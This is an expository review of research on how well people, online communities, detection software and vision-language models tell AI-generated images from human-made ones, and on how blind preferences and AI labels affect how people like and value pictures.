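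Reddit's r/RealOrAI community offers a test outside the laboratory. Members post images, videos or audio clips and discuss whether they are real. For posts whose submitter already knows the answer, a bot publishes the group's verdict after twelve hours, followed by the answer. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, compared the two for 285 such posts and found that the group was correct on 72.3% of them. It missed 24 of the 119 AI items and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.27.

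This is much better than the typical individual did in the AI Art Turing Test, but the two results are not directly comparable. Most of the posts contained photographs or videos. The group correctly judged 29 of the 38 that contained digital art, but 38 posts are too few to say much about art. Submitters also confirmed the answer for only 37% of the posts of this type, and those posts may differ from the rest.

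Discussion also lets people use evidence from outside the picture. In about 4% of individual comments, people tried to trace an item to its source, but such evidence was 4.3 times as common in the bot's summaries of the group's reasoning. One member who finds the original photograph can correct everybody else. But an early mistake may also spread, because members can read each other's comments.

Over a year of practice with answers, the community's overall accuracy did not change detectably, but its members grew more suspicious. The odds that they would flag a real item as AI rose by about 16% a month, while their accuracy on AI items improved at a similar rate. New members and better generators may have hidden some learning, so this is weak evidence against practice.

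### Software

A classifier is a program that learns to sort images from large numbers of labelled examples. Ha and colleagues also ran five detection programs on their human-made and AI-made pictures, leaving out the few cases in which a program was unsure. The table also includes their expert artists, and a combination in which the more confident of Hive and one expert decided each case:

| Detector | Accuracy | Human-made pictures called AI | AI-made pictures missed |
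|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| Optic | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| Illuminarty | 73% | 67% | 5% |
| DIRE (most accurate version) | 55% | 99% | 1% |
| DE-FAKE | 50% | 42% | 56% |
| Expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive plus one expert | 92% | 8% | 8% |

Hive, a commercial service, clearly did better than the experts, but results varied widely between programs. DIRE did no better than a program that answered "AI" every time, and Illuminarty wrongly labelled two thirds of the human art as AI-generated.

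At the rates in the table, Hive would have caught about 97 of the 100 AI-made entries in the competition described earlier and wrongly flagged none of the 900 human-made ones. Hive made no errors on the study's 280 human-made works, but that result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag roughly ten entries in the competition, compared with about 187 for an expert.

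Like the experts, Hive did worst on images from Firefly. It recognised 91% of them, compared with all of those from Stable Diffusion XL. Ha and colleagues suspect that Hive's developers had fewer Firefly images to train on. Software has an advantage over human viewers because a company can retrain it for everyone at once. By April 2024, Hive could name 27 generators as the source of an image, up from nine at the time of the main test.

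Ha and colleagues conclude that people and software work best together, but their figures support this only in part. On ordinary pictures, adding an expert lowered Hive's accuracy from 98% to 92%, because the expert sometimes overruled it confidently but wrongly. On deliberately altered images, where the software was less accurate, the combination did better than either alone. People and software may complement each other because they rely on different features. In *Human vs. AI*, people mostly looked at distinct objects, while the software responded mainly to fine detail and edges. The challenge is to find a rule for when the person should overrule the software.

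General-purpose AI models can now do this task too. Kim and colleagues gave the portraits from the earlier study to 19 vision-language models, which can answer questions about images. In June 2026, the best model scored 87%, about the same as adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%, clearly above the 88.5% scored by people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but also labelled 23% of the real ones as AI, so its balanced score was 88.6%. The weakest model scored 58%.

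Their best scores overstate how consistent these models are. Across six runs with different example portraits, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the images, partly because of random variation. The portraits had been on a public website since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them.

The reasons the models gave deserve even more caution. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin, its accuracy was 24 points higher than usual on AI-made portraits but 78 points lower than usual on real ones. The description mostly followed from the verdict, so an artist accused of using AI should not have to answer such an explanation as if it were independent evidence.

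Software also tends to work less well on images found online than results from clean test sets suggest. Kamali and colleagues, in their paper on the analysts, cite a benchmark of online images on which leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77. F1 combines the share of AI images a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. They add that a detector trained on one generator may miss images from the next.

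In 2026, the best software can probably detect unaltered images from familiar generators better than most people can. Its performance on current AI art is much less certain. The 98% figure is for one company's program on pictures from five generators of early 2024, and there seems to be no comparable public test on paintings and illustrations from current generators.

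## Which pictures do people prefer when the maker is hidden?

When viewers aren't told who made the pictures, they have preferred AI-made ones in some experiments and human-made ones in others. The outcome seems to depend mostly on which pictures the researchers chose, and less on whether viewers can tell the two apart, since a person can correctly guess that a picture is AI-made and still like it better.

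### Liking what people can detect

The clearest example is the Australian experiment in which 137 students tried to pick out the DALL-E 2 picture in each of fifty pairs. Van Hees and colleagues generated the DALL-E 2 pictures with prompts such as "Paul Cezanne style still life painting", to match real works from the Baroque to Post-Impressionism. A separate group of 127 students saw the same pairs and clicked on the picture they liked more. Nobody told them that AI was involved, and fifty random filler pairs helped hide the pattern.

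Students asked to identify the AI-made picture did so more often than chance, and students asked which picture they liked more also chose the AI-made one more than half the time. The average preference score was 0.48 standard deviations above 50%, and the average detection score was 0.31 above. These effects are modest. With fifty pairs, guessing alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the actual figure was probably no more than about 12. If so, students preferred the AI-made picture in roughly 53% to 56% of pairs and detected it in 52% to 54%.

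Students were more likely to prefer the AI-made picture in pairs where the other group was more likely to identify it. The correlation across the fifty pairs was 0.42, with a plausible range of about 0.16 to 0.63. Different students did the two tasks, so the correlation couldn't have come from people making their own answers agree. Differences in brightness, contrast and pixel variety didn't explain it either.

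Viewers can prefer AI-made pictures without being able to identify them. To detect an AI-made picture, a viewer has to notice a difference and know which maker it points to. To prefer the picture, the viewer only has to find the difference pleasant. For example, a human painting of a garden in muddy greens might hang beside a generated one with brighter flowers and a tidy path leading into sunlight. The same tidiness might make one person think a computer made the second picture and another think it looks lovely. van Hees and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 2 was trained on images that were already popular. Developers of newer generators also train them directly to produce pictures that people find attractive.

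Huang and colleagues think the result suggests that identifying a picture's maker and liking the picture involve partly different mental processes. That may be true, but the same correlation could arise if one visible feature influenced both answers.

Some details of the experiment favoured the AI-made pictures. The researchers left out famous paintings, but DALL-E 2 had probably learned from them, so its pictures could borrow from a painter's best-known works while the real ones came from the rest of the painter's output. The researchers also cropped the paintings to squares, which removed some of their composition, and showed everything at a very small size, which hid most of the brushwork. Van Hees and colleagues acknowledge that the omission of famous works and the digital format may both have helped AI. The results seem to show that students liked these imitations slightly more than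 small reproductions of lesser-known works, which is a much narrower finding than a general preference for AI art.

### Why the experiments disagree

Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found a much larger preference for AI-made pictures. They asked 201 British adults to rate twenty images from Midjourney v4 and twenty human-made ones, in styles from Impressionism to traditional Japanese art. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI-made images averaged 59.2 for liking and the human-made ones 47.3. The AI-made images also scored about ten points higher for positive emotion. Participants could not reliably tell the sources apart, and on average they rated the AI-made images as very slightly more likely to be human-made.

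A 12-point gap is too large to attribute to chance in the selection of twenty pictures. If average liking varied by 10 to 15 points from picture to picture, chance would usually produce a gap of 3 to 5 points. But biased selection could easily produce a gap of 12. Grassini and Koivisto repeated each prompt until the AI image was acceptable, but took the human works from image searches for copyright-free art without considering their attractiveness. They warn readers not to treat the two sets as a fair comparison.

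BGSU's *Machine learning* (2023) describes an experiment at Bowling Green State University in which Andrew Samo and Scott Highhouse showed people a series of pictures, without mentioning AI, and asked them to rate the pictures on 30 to 50 aesthetic qualities. Human-made works scored higher, mainly on self-reflection, attraction, nostalgia and amusement. When the researchers later asked who had made the pictures, participants were right only 50% to 60% of the time and had little confidence in their answers.

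Samo suggests that viewers may sense small faults in AI-made pictures without being able to name them, much as an almost-human robot can seem unsettling. The experiment did not test this explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the Australian students' tendency to prefer the pictures that others could identify as AI-made.

The table sets these results beside two others:

| Study | Generator | Human-made pictures | What viewers did | Preferred |
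|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Hees and colleagues | DALL-E 2 | Lesser-known works by famous painters | Chose within pairs | AI-made |
| Grassini and Koivisto | Midjourney v4 | Copyright-free works from image searches | Rated from 0 to 100 | AI-made |
| Samo and Highhouse, in BGSU's account | – | Works by Cézanne and Klee, among others | Rated 30 to 50 qualities | Human-made |
| Gajewska | DALL-E 2 | Two paintings | Rated from 1 to 5 | One of each |
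| Astral Codex Ten | Various, up to 2024 | Well-regarded works from 1435 onwards | Named one favourite of fifty | AI-made, slightly |

The choice of generator can't fully explain why preferences varied, because DALL-E 2 pictures were tested twice with different results. Preferences also weren't stronger with newer generators, since the AI Art Turing Test used the most recent pictures and its result was close to a tie.

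The rating method may matter somewhat more. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) got conflicting results in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* from 250 people who rated pictures on a scale and 102 who chose between two. People preferred human art when they had to choose, and the researchers suspect that ratings are often not sensitive enough to detect such preferences. That could explain why some experiments find no difference. It can't explain why people prefer human art in some experiments and AI art in others, because the Australian students also had to choose and they chose AI. The wording of the questions doesn't explain this either. Samo and Highhouse asked about positive emotions, as did Grassini and Koivisto, but the two studies got opposite results.

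There is more direct evidence that the choice of pictures can affect which kind people prefer. Gajewska's students rated two AI-made and two human-made paintings for aesthetic value. In one pair, the AI-made picture was rated higher, at 3.9 to 2.7, and in the other the human painting was rated higher, at 3.4 to 3.0. Gajewska would have found a clear preference for AI art using only the first pair, and a preference for human art using only the second.

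The same problem affects the AI Art Turing Test, even with fifty pictures and thousands of voters. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two most popular pictures were AI-made, as were six of the top ten. But many of the popular AI-made pictures were Impressionist, and the set contained only one human Impressionist work, an unpopular Gauguin. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works take the top two places and six of the top ten.

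In Chen and colleagues' analysis, 55.6% of participants chose an AI-made favourite, slightly more than the 52% of pictures that were AI-made. Most of the difference came from one AI-made street scene, *Riverside Cafe*, which 642 people chose. Without that picture and the people who chose it, AI-made pictures made up 51% of the set and drew 52.3% of the favourites.

There seem to be no published blind ratings by critics or curators from 2025 or 2026, and hardly any by artists. The closest evidence is the Chinese experiment in which trained ink painters, who did not know who or what had made each work, gave AI-made works much lower marks for authenticity than untrained viewers did, but similar marks for expressiveness. For *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve artists from five European countries to grade ChatGPT's imitations of their own works. The artists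 found that the imitations lacked context and a sense of intention, and likened them to a paraphrase. But they knew where the pictures came from and were comparing them with their own art, so their verdict is weak evidence of how they would have judged the same pictures blind.

### Favourites and the belief that a person made them

The AI Art Turing Test also shows a link between liking a picture and believing that a person made it. Participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other people judged the same pictures.

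Such a gap could arise because some people call nearly everything human, or because some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues controlled for both with fixed effects, a method that compares each answer with what one would expect from how often that person says "human" and how often people call that picture human. Suppose that 55% of people call a picture human, and that a particular viewer says "human" five percentage points more often than average. The expected figure is then 60%. If the picture is this viewer's favourite, the figure is about 82%, because being the favourite adds 22.1 percentage points on average.

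The link between favouring a picture and judging it human-made was positive for all fifty pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. It was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) and human-made ones (22.4), so it isn't simply a matter of people recognising good human art. Liking a picture made people about 21 points more accurate if it was human-made and about 21 points less accurate if it was AI-made. In signal detection terms, people's cut-off for their favourites shifted about two thirds of a standard deviation towards answering "human", while their sensitivity to the difference between human and AI art was only slightly higher.

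This finding and the Australian result, in which the better-liked AI pictures were easier to identify, can both hold because van Hees and colleagues compared pictures with one another, whereas Chen and colleagues compared people looking at the same picture. For example, almost everyone could see that *Ancient Gate* was AI-made, yet 22% of the people who liked it best thought that a person had made it, compared with 9% of everyone else. Liking a picture can make a viewer more likely to think a person made it, even if most viewers still judge correctly from how it looks. If the Australian detection group had relied mainly on liking and called the prettier picture in each pair human, the correlation across pairs would have been negative.

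Chen and colleagues discuss four possible reasons for the link. One is that people enjoy a picture more because they already believe a person made it. If so, the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and it was. It was 24.8 points among the most negative participants, but still 16.6 points, or two thirds as large, among the most positive. Those who rate AI art very highly might still care about human authorship, but the survey didn't measure this.

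The influence may also run the other way. Viewers moved by a picture may reason that someone with something to express must have made it, which the researchers call the "beauty-is-human" inference. They also looked for it in poetry by reanalysing an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and, after rating each one, guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of a "human" answer, even though the AI-written poems got higher ratings on average. Since the rating came first, readers can't have chosen it to fit an answer they had already given. But they may have suspected an AI while reading and lowered their rating for that reason.

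Alternatively, some impression of the picture may affect both answers. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the link, which was just as strong (22.6 points) among people who had seen none of the pictures before. A feeling that the details are deliberate is harder to rule out, because an AI-made picture can give that impression too. Fixed effects can't remove it because it is one person's reaction to one picture.

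The last possibility is that people want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just called a picture a machine's work may hesitate to name it as a favourite. This would link the two answers whichever question came first, and question order made no difference in the 2018 experiment on computer art by Chamberlain and colleagues.

All four accounts predict a positive link, and more than one may be true. The data can't separate them, because nobody changed how much people enjoyed a picture without changing the picture itself, and participants named their favourite only after judging all fifty. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that might help, in which researchers would lift viewers' mood, with music for example, and remind some of them that the music may be affecting how they feel. The reminder should weaken the link if people use pleasure as evidence of a human maker, but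 make little difference if belief comes first and enjoyment follows.

### The favourites of people who dislike AI art

After the test, participants rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues compared these opinions with the favourites people had named:

| Opinion of AI art | People | Favourite was AI-made | AI-made favourites believed human | All favourites AI-made and believed human |
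|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 1,106 | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 1,891 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 2,181 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 2,620 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 1,270 | 60% | 56% | 34% |

More than a third of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it, even though this group was the most accurate overall.

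As a group, these people leaned slightly towards human art, since only 47% of them chose an AI-made favourite from a set that was 52% AI-made. Their two most popular pictures were AI-made, as were half of their top ten, but Astral Codex Ten goes too far in saying that they still preferred AI paintings to human ones.

The participants who disliked AI art misjudged their AI-made favourites so often partly because they chose convincing ones. Other participants judged those pictures human 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the AI-made favourites of the most positive group. But even when people from the two groups had chosen the same AI-made picture, those who disliked AI art were about nine percentage points more likely to believe that a person had made it. They may have been reluctant to credit a machine with something they loved. Participants gave their opinion of AI art at the end, so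 mistaking the good AI pictures for human work may also have lowered that opinion.

Someone can dislike most AI art and love an exceptional example without being a hypocrite, just as someone who dislikes most opera can love *Tosca*.

### Do viewers sense intention?

Well before image generators were common, psychologists asked whether viewers can sense a mind behind a picture. Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, paired paintings by abstract expressionists with paintings by children and animals, and asked students which they liked more and which was the better work. Yong (2011), in *A child couldn’t paint that*, reports that the researchers tested 32 art students and 40 psychology students, and matched the pairs for colour, line quality, brushstroke and medium. Some pairs had no labels, and others had correct or swapped labels.

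Both groups of students preferred the professional works. In *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (Winner, 2018), participants judged the artist's painting better 65% of the time without labels, 79% with correct labels and 62% with swapped ones. When they chose the artist's work, they were more likely to cite planning, skill or intention as a reason. In a later study, people who knew that each pair contained one artist's work picked it out 63% of the time. That is a d′ of about 0.47, so people tell a Rothko from a child's painting about as well as Alexander's readers told AI art from human art.

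Winner's group then showed the paintings one at a time, without mentioning children or animals, and asked for ratings on six qualities. The artists' works scored higher on only two, intention and visual structure. *Traces of Intentionality* (Straffon, Perea-García and colleagues, 2025) found something similar without famous artists, by comparing quick abstracts by untrained adults with paintings by chimpanzees. Viewers correctly judged whether a person or a chimpanzee had made a painting 69% of the time. Another group rated the human paintings about 9 points out of 100 higher for intention, 12 for balance and 14 for organisation, and tended to like paintings with more of these qualities. In the statistical analysis, perceived intention accounted for about a quarter of the link between composition and liking, and the rest was direct.

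These experiments suggest that people infer intention largely from how a picture is arranged, which helps explain why AI-made pictures are harder to judge. Unlike a chimpanzee, a generator has learned from millions of balanced compositions and can reproduce the arrangement. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which viewers also perceived intention in computer-generated art. When viewers compared artists' pictures with those by children and animals, they usually credited the one they liked to an artist, and they were usually right. They may do the same with AI-made pictures, but they are often wrong.

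### What a blind test leaves out

A blind test keeps opinions about AI from affecting the ratings, at least if viewers don't suspect that AI is involved. It also hides most of the information viewers need to judge originality. When DALL-E 2 responds to the prompt "Claude Monet style garden painting", it uses a style that Monet had to develop. A student choosing between two unlabeled garden pictures has no reason to give Monet credit for this, and may even prefer the imitation.

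Asking about creativity instead of liking can give a different answer. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), 255 people rated pictures made in response to a visual starting point. They rated visual artists' pictures the most creative, followed by non-artists' pictures and then those from image generators. People who generally respond more strongly to art gave higher ratings throughout but ranked the groups in much the same order. Creativity ratings also depend on what else the rater has seen. Alexander writes that no human he knows of has made the exact type of bird in *Weird Bird*, an AI-made picture in the test, but a specialist in illustration might know of one.

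These tests also leave out variety. If people give a picture 7 out of 10 at first sight, a hundred near-copies shown to a hundred different people will also average 7, but anyone who saw all hundred would be bored. Alexander mostly kept the DALL-E house style out of his test, and he suggests in Astral Codex Ten that people who say they loathe AI art may just be tired of seeing so many pictures in that style. His test couldn't show whether they are right. A better test would ask people to rate whole collections, for example forty pictures from one generator and forty by one illustrator.

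None of these experiments had people look at the pictures again, either. The Australian students saw each pair for three seconds, long enough to notice colour and mood but not a doorway that leads nowhere. Ilzo, the artist who criticised *Ancient Gate*, complained that AI art looks good to non-artists but "on close inspection looks terrible". Researchers could test this by hanging unlabelled prints in people's homes and asking about them on the first day and again after a few months. Some human paintings would no doubt lose their appeal too, but there is no evidence yet on whether AI-made ones lose more of it.

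## How does an AI label change what a picture is worth to people?

People generally value a picture less when it is labeled as AI-generated, and the label lowers their estimates of its price more than it lowers their liking for it. Whether they also spend less on it is much less clear. The few experiments with real payments mostly found no drop in spending, though only one of them sold pictures.

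To measure the effect of a label, researchers show participants the same painting, randomly labelled "human-made" for some and "AI-made" for others. Because both groups see the same painting, a reliable difference between their average ratings must come from the label.

Experiments can measure the effect of an AI label regardless of who made the pictures, and some use only AI-made pictures while others use only human-made ones. Comparing AI-made pictures labeled as AI with human-made pictures labeled as human would mix the label's effect with the preference people show when they don't know who made the pictures. Participants who ignore or disbelieve the label make the measured effect smaller than the effect on someone who accepts it.

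### Liking falls a little and estimated value falls more

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six label experiments with 2,965 people in total. In the first, 119 Americans rated 28 images from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. Each person saw 14 images labeled as human-made and 14 labeled as AI-made. Images with the AI label scored lower overall (effect size d = 0.51), even though more than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without labels.

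The AI label lowered ratings by an average of only 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. Horton and colleagues got their effect size of 0.51 by dividing that drop by how much it varied from person to person, which was about 0.35 points. If the individual drops follow a normal curve, about 70% of participants rated the AI-labelled images lower on average. So the effect was small but fairly consistent. The drop was largest for how expensive and how skilfully made the image seemed (0.45 and 0.30 points), while liking fell by only 0.12.

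Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, found much the same pattern. They showed 149 people thirty pictures from the AI art website ArtBreeder, with randomly assigned labels. Their published effect sizes are 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth, but they calculated d differently. Dividing their t statistics by the square root of the number of participants puts both studies on one scale:

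| What people rated | Horton and colleagues | Bellaiche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Beauty | – | 0.29 |
| Emotion | 0.27 | – |
| Skill | 0.48 | – |
| Profundity | – | 0.63 |
| Expense or worth | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The two studies agree closely on liking. The effects on price are bigger but harder to interpret, because both teams asked what the picture *was* worth, and a participant could answer by predicting what other buyers would pay. Someone who doesn't care who made a picture, but thinks other buyers do, should give the AI-labelled picture a lower figure.

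*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis of many such studies, found that an AI label had small negative effects on how people perceived basic visual features and on their emotions and liking. The effect on judgments of meaning, which include skill and creativity, was moderate. Results varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger in online studies than in laboratories or galleries. It also quotes de Rooij's warning that many experiments describe the AI as an autonomous artist, which is not how artists normally use it and may provoke a stronger reaction.

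### Seeing both labels

In the experiments above, every participant saw both labels, which makes the contrast obvious and may lead some people to guess what the researchers are looking for. In their second experiment, Horton and colleagues therefore showed 415 people the same 28 images with either AI labels, no labels, or a warning that some unspecified images were AI-made. AI labels still lowered ratings of expense and skill compared with no labels, but had no reliable effect on qualities such as colour and complexity. The warning alone also lowered ratings of skill. In the AI-label group, 87% of people still counted the vast majority of the images as art.

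An AI label seems to lower liking by about the same amount whether people see the AI and human labels together or one at a time. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 65 people pairs of AI-made paintings, with one labelled as AI-made and the other as human-made. The AI label lowered liking by 0.42 points out of 7. When they later showed pictures one at a time, with each person still seeing both labels, the drop was 0.40 to 0.45 points in the two comparable groups. A shopper scrolling through a mix of labelled works is in a similar position.

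Horton and colleagues also asked whether human art gains from the comparison. In their fourth experiment, 789 people each saw two paintings. These are the average ratings and estimates for the second one:

| Label on the second painting | Label on the first | Creativity | Estimated value | Estimated hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.62 | $148 | 36 |
| Human | AI | 4.85 | $153 | 33 |
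| AI | Human | 4.24 | $112 | 18 |

The AI label reduced the estimated value by a quarter. People rated a human-labelled picture as more creative when they saw it after an AI-labelled one. They also valued it $5 higher, but that difference is far smaller than its margin of error. In a fifth experiment, with 709 people, there was again a small gain in perceived creativity. The estimated value rose by $35, but the figure was too uncertain to rule out chance. So there is good evidence that the contrast with AI art helps human artists' reputation for creativity, but only weak evidence that it raises their prices.

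### A penalty for AI or a premium for human work?

If people rate work labelled as human-made above work labelled as AI-made, they could be marking the human work up, marking the AI work down, or both. Adding a group that sees no label can help separate these effects. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* examined persuasive writing, and MIT Sloan reports that people who knew the source favoured the human writers' content but showed no aversion to the AI's. This suggests that they marked the human work up. In Horton's second experiment, however, AI-labelled pictures scored below unlabelled ones, which suggests that people marked the AI work down.

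These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because people who see no label still make assumptions about the maker. Suppose they value a picture at H if they know a person made it and at A if they know an AI did. Suppose also that, without a label, they think there is a probability p that a person made it and value it accordingly, at U. Then:

$$U = pH + (1-p)A$$

$$\text{penalty} = U - A = p(H-A), \qquad \text{premium} = H - U = (1-p)(H-A)$$

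How much of the $37 gap in Horton's fourth experiment looks like a penalty for AI, and how much like a premium for human work, depends on who people think made the unlabelled pictures. If they are 90% sure that an unlabelled picture is human-made, $33 looks like a penalty and $4 like a premium. If they think it is equally likely to be either, the penalty and the premium are about $18 each, even though their attitude to AI is the same. Horton's unlabelled images probably resembled the first case, since people in an earlier test had thought most of them were human-made. As AI-made pictures become more common, the same preference should look less like a penalty and more like a premium.

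To find a penalty or premium without these assumptions, researchers would have to ask viewers who see no label how likely they think it is that AI made the picture. They could then check whether U is above or below the value the formula predicts.

### When the label starts to matter

Wang and colleagues tested whether the label affects people's first impressions or their later reflection. They showed 126 students AI-made pictures that other students had been unable to pick out reliably in pairs. Everyone clicked a button to confirm the label before each picture appeared. One group then saw the picture for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The other group looked for at least five seconds with nothing to memorise.

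The AI label lowered liking by 0.11 points in the rapid group and 0.45 in the slower one. The groups differed mainly in how they rated the AI-labelled pictures, which averaged 5.27 in the rapid group and 4.79 in the slower one. Human-labelled pictures averaged 5.39 and 5.24, respectively.

The researchers conclude that the bias arises mainly during reflection. That is plausible, but the groups also received different instructions. The rapid group had to rate "visual appeal" by intuition, while the slower group had to consider the picture's "intended creative meaning" and deeper significance. People thinking about what a maker intended have an obvious reason to care who the maker was. A clearer test would vary the viewing time and keep the instructions the same.

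In a third experiment, half of 127 people read a description of about 30 words with each picture. The descriptions pointed out visual features and suggested a possible meaning, without mentioning a maker's intentions. They reduced the label's effect on liking from 0.40 to 0.12. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater interest in the pictures, because the descriptions raised ratings of interest but not of immediate pleasure. The evidence for this is weak because the descriptions didn't reliably shrink the label's effect on interest, and the effect through interest didn't differ reliably from the effect through pleasure.

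The label can also change an opinion someone has already formed. Chen and colleagues cite work in which people rated pictures without knowing the source, then lowered their ratings when they learned that an AI had made the pictures.

### Who marks AI pictures down

Gu and Li (2022), in *Who made the paintings*, found a label effect among people trained in art but not among others. They used twelve paintings by little-known human artists, half in Chinese styles and half in Western ones. Participants read either that a system called AlphaART had generated the paintings or that famous artists had made them. In their second study, 143 people with art training or art jobs and 156 without gave these averages:

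| | Art-trained, AI label | Art-trained, artist label | Untrained, AI label | Untrained, artist label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (0–100) | 59.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Wish to buy (1–7) | 4.16 | 4.75 | 4.46 | 4.43 |
| Wish to collect (1–7) | 4.29 | 5.17 | 4.57 | 4.68 |

For liking, the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The comparison label also described the artists as famous, so the experts may have been responding partly to fame. In their first study, 106 untrained people showed no reliable label effect, but with 53 people per label, the AI label's effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a 3-point increase in liking to a decrease of almost 12 points.

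Horton and colleagues found little sign that experience in art changed their results. But their online participants probably included few professionals, whereas Gu and Li recruited at an art academy. Artists may well react more strongly to an AI label than other people do. It would help to repeat the experiment with "an artist" in place of "famous artists".

The evidence is also mixed on whether the label effect depends on people's attitudes to AI or their age. In Horton's fifth experiment, the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for people's opinions of AI. In a second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, with 148 participants, the label affected liking slightly less among people who felt more positive about AI. De Rooij's meta-analysis found a stronger bias in studies with older participants, but Bellaiche's first study found no link with age. The meta-analysis compares different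 studies, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

### When a person was involved

In their sixth experiment, Horton and colleagues tested whether crediting a human partner reduces the effect of an AI label. They showed 527 people two paintings. The first was labelled as either human-made or AI-made, and the second was always credited to an artist, Avery Taylor, "collaborating with an artificial intelligence program". On average, people valued the collaboration at $127 less than a human-labelled first painting and $30 more than an AI-labelled one. They rated its creativity 0.58 points lower than that of the human-labelled painting and 0.46 points higher than that of the AI-labelled one.

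If both groups valued the collaboration about equally, naming a human partner restored around 44% of the perceived creativity lost to the AI label but only 19% of the lost monetary value. The monetary figure is very rough, because a few huge valuations can greatly shift an average. The wording was also unfavourable to the artist because it described a program able to imagine and paint "entirely of its own accord", so an illustrator who used AI for a background could reasonably expect a smaller discount.

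How much of the work people credited to the artist depended on what they had just seen. They credited Taylor with 54% after an AI-labelled painting, but 37% after a human-labelled one. An artist who works with AI therefore has a reason to show the result beside fully AI-generated images.

### What people pay

People risk nothing by saying that a picture is worth less, but in an auction with real money, a bidder who understates a picture's value may lose it. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a laboratory auction of human-made and AI-made pictures, which they first screened so that people couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The title of their 2025 working paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, gives the main finding.

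Heinrich and colleagues (2026) registered a larger version of the study under the same title. In it, each participant has £12 and bids on ten small prints, knowing whether they are AI-made or human-made. The highest of four bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what a print is worth to you, because bidding more risks overpaying and bidding less risks losing the print at a price you would have accepted.

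A small experiment can miss a modest discount and make bidders look indifferent to the label. The planned larger experiment needs 252 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.25, which is a difference of about 58p given the spread of bids in the first auction. The title of the team's next working paper, announced in TUHH's *A Silver Lining?* (2026), also no longer includes the word "indifference", so it would be unwise to treat the first result as settled.

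Two experiments outside visual art also found that an AI label did not reduce spending. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story with a human or an AI label. People rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay or do as much to finish it. This is the clearest evidence that a label can change people's opinions without changing their behaviour, because the experiment measured both in the same people.

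*Creative destruction* (2026) did something similar with computer games. Consumers tried games that other participants or an AI had designed and stated how much they would pay to keep playing, under rules that rewarded honest answers. Only some of them learned who had designed the games. Because the two kinds of game differed in quality, the experiment compares the human advantage with and without disclosure:

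$$\text{label effect} = (H - A)_{\text{told}} - (H - A)_{\text{not told}}$$

Disclosure did not raise demand for the human-designed games. However, the human designers had worked with an AI coding agent, so the choice was between games made by a person using AI and games made by AI alone.

These results suggest that the drop in estimated worth overstates how ordinary buyers would react to an AI label when choosing something inexpensive for themselves. They don't show that a gallery could add the label without losing money, because a small print, the end of a story and a minute of play are cheap things that people mainly buy to enjoy. Someone who spends thousands on a painting may also care about resale, prestige or the artist's career.

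### Possible causes

An AI label gives people several reasons to think less of a picture, and experiments that change only the label can't separate their effects. The most obvious possible reason is that people think the picture took less effort. In Horton's fourth experiment, the AI label halved the estimated hours of work, and in the sixth it lowered estimated hours by 77% and estimated value by 62%. Bellaiche and colleagues also found that labeling a picture as human-made rather than AI-made raised liking more when people thought the picture had taken more effort. But people rated effort after seeing the label and the picture, so they may have assumed that pictures they already liked took more work.

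People judged a human-labelled painting more creative when it followed an AI-labelled one, but their estimates of the hours it took did not rise, so effort can't easily explain the gain. Not everyone thinks AI art is effortless, either. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), participants in an AI art competition said that AI art takes effort and creativity, though not skill. To isolate effort, researchers could tell viewers how long a picture took as well as who made it. If effort is the main cause, people should value the same image more when it is labelled as AI-assisted work that took sixty hours than when it is labelled as a human sketch that took ten minutes.

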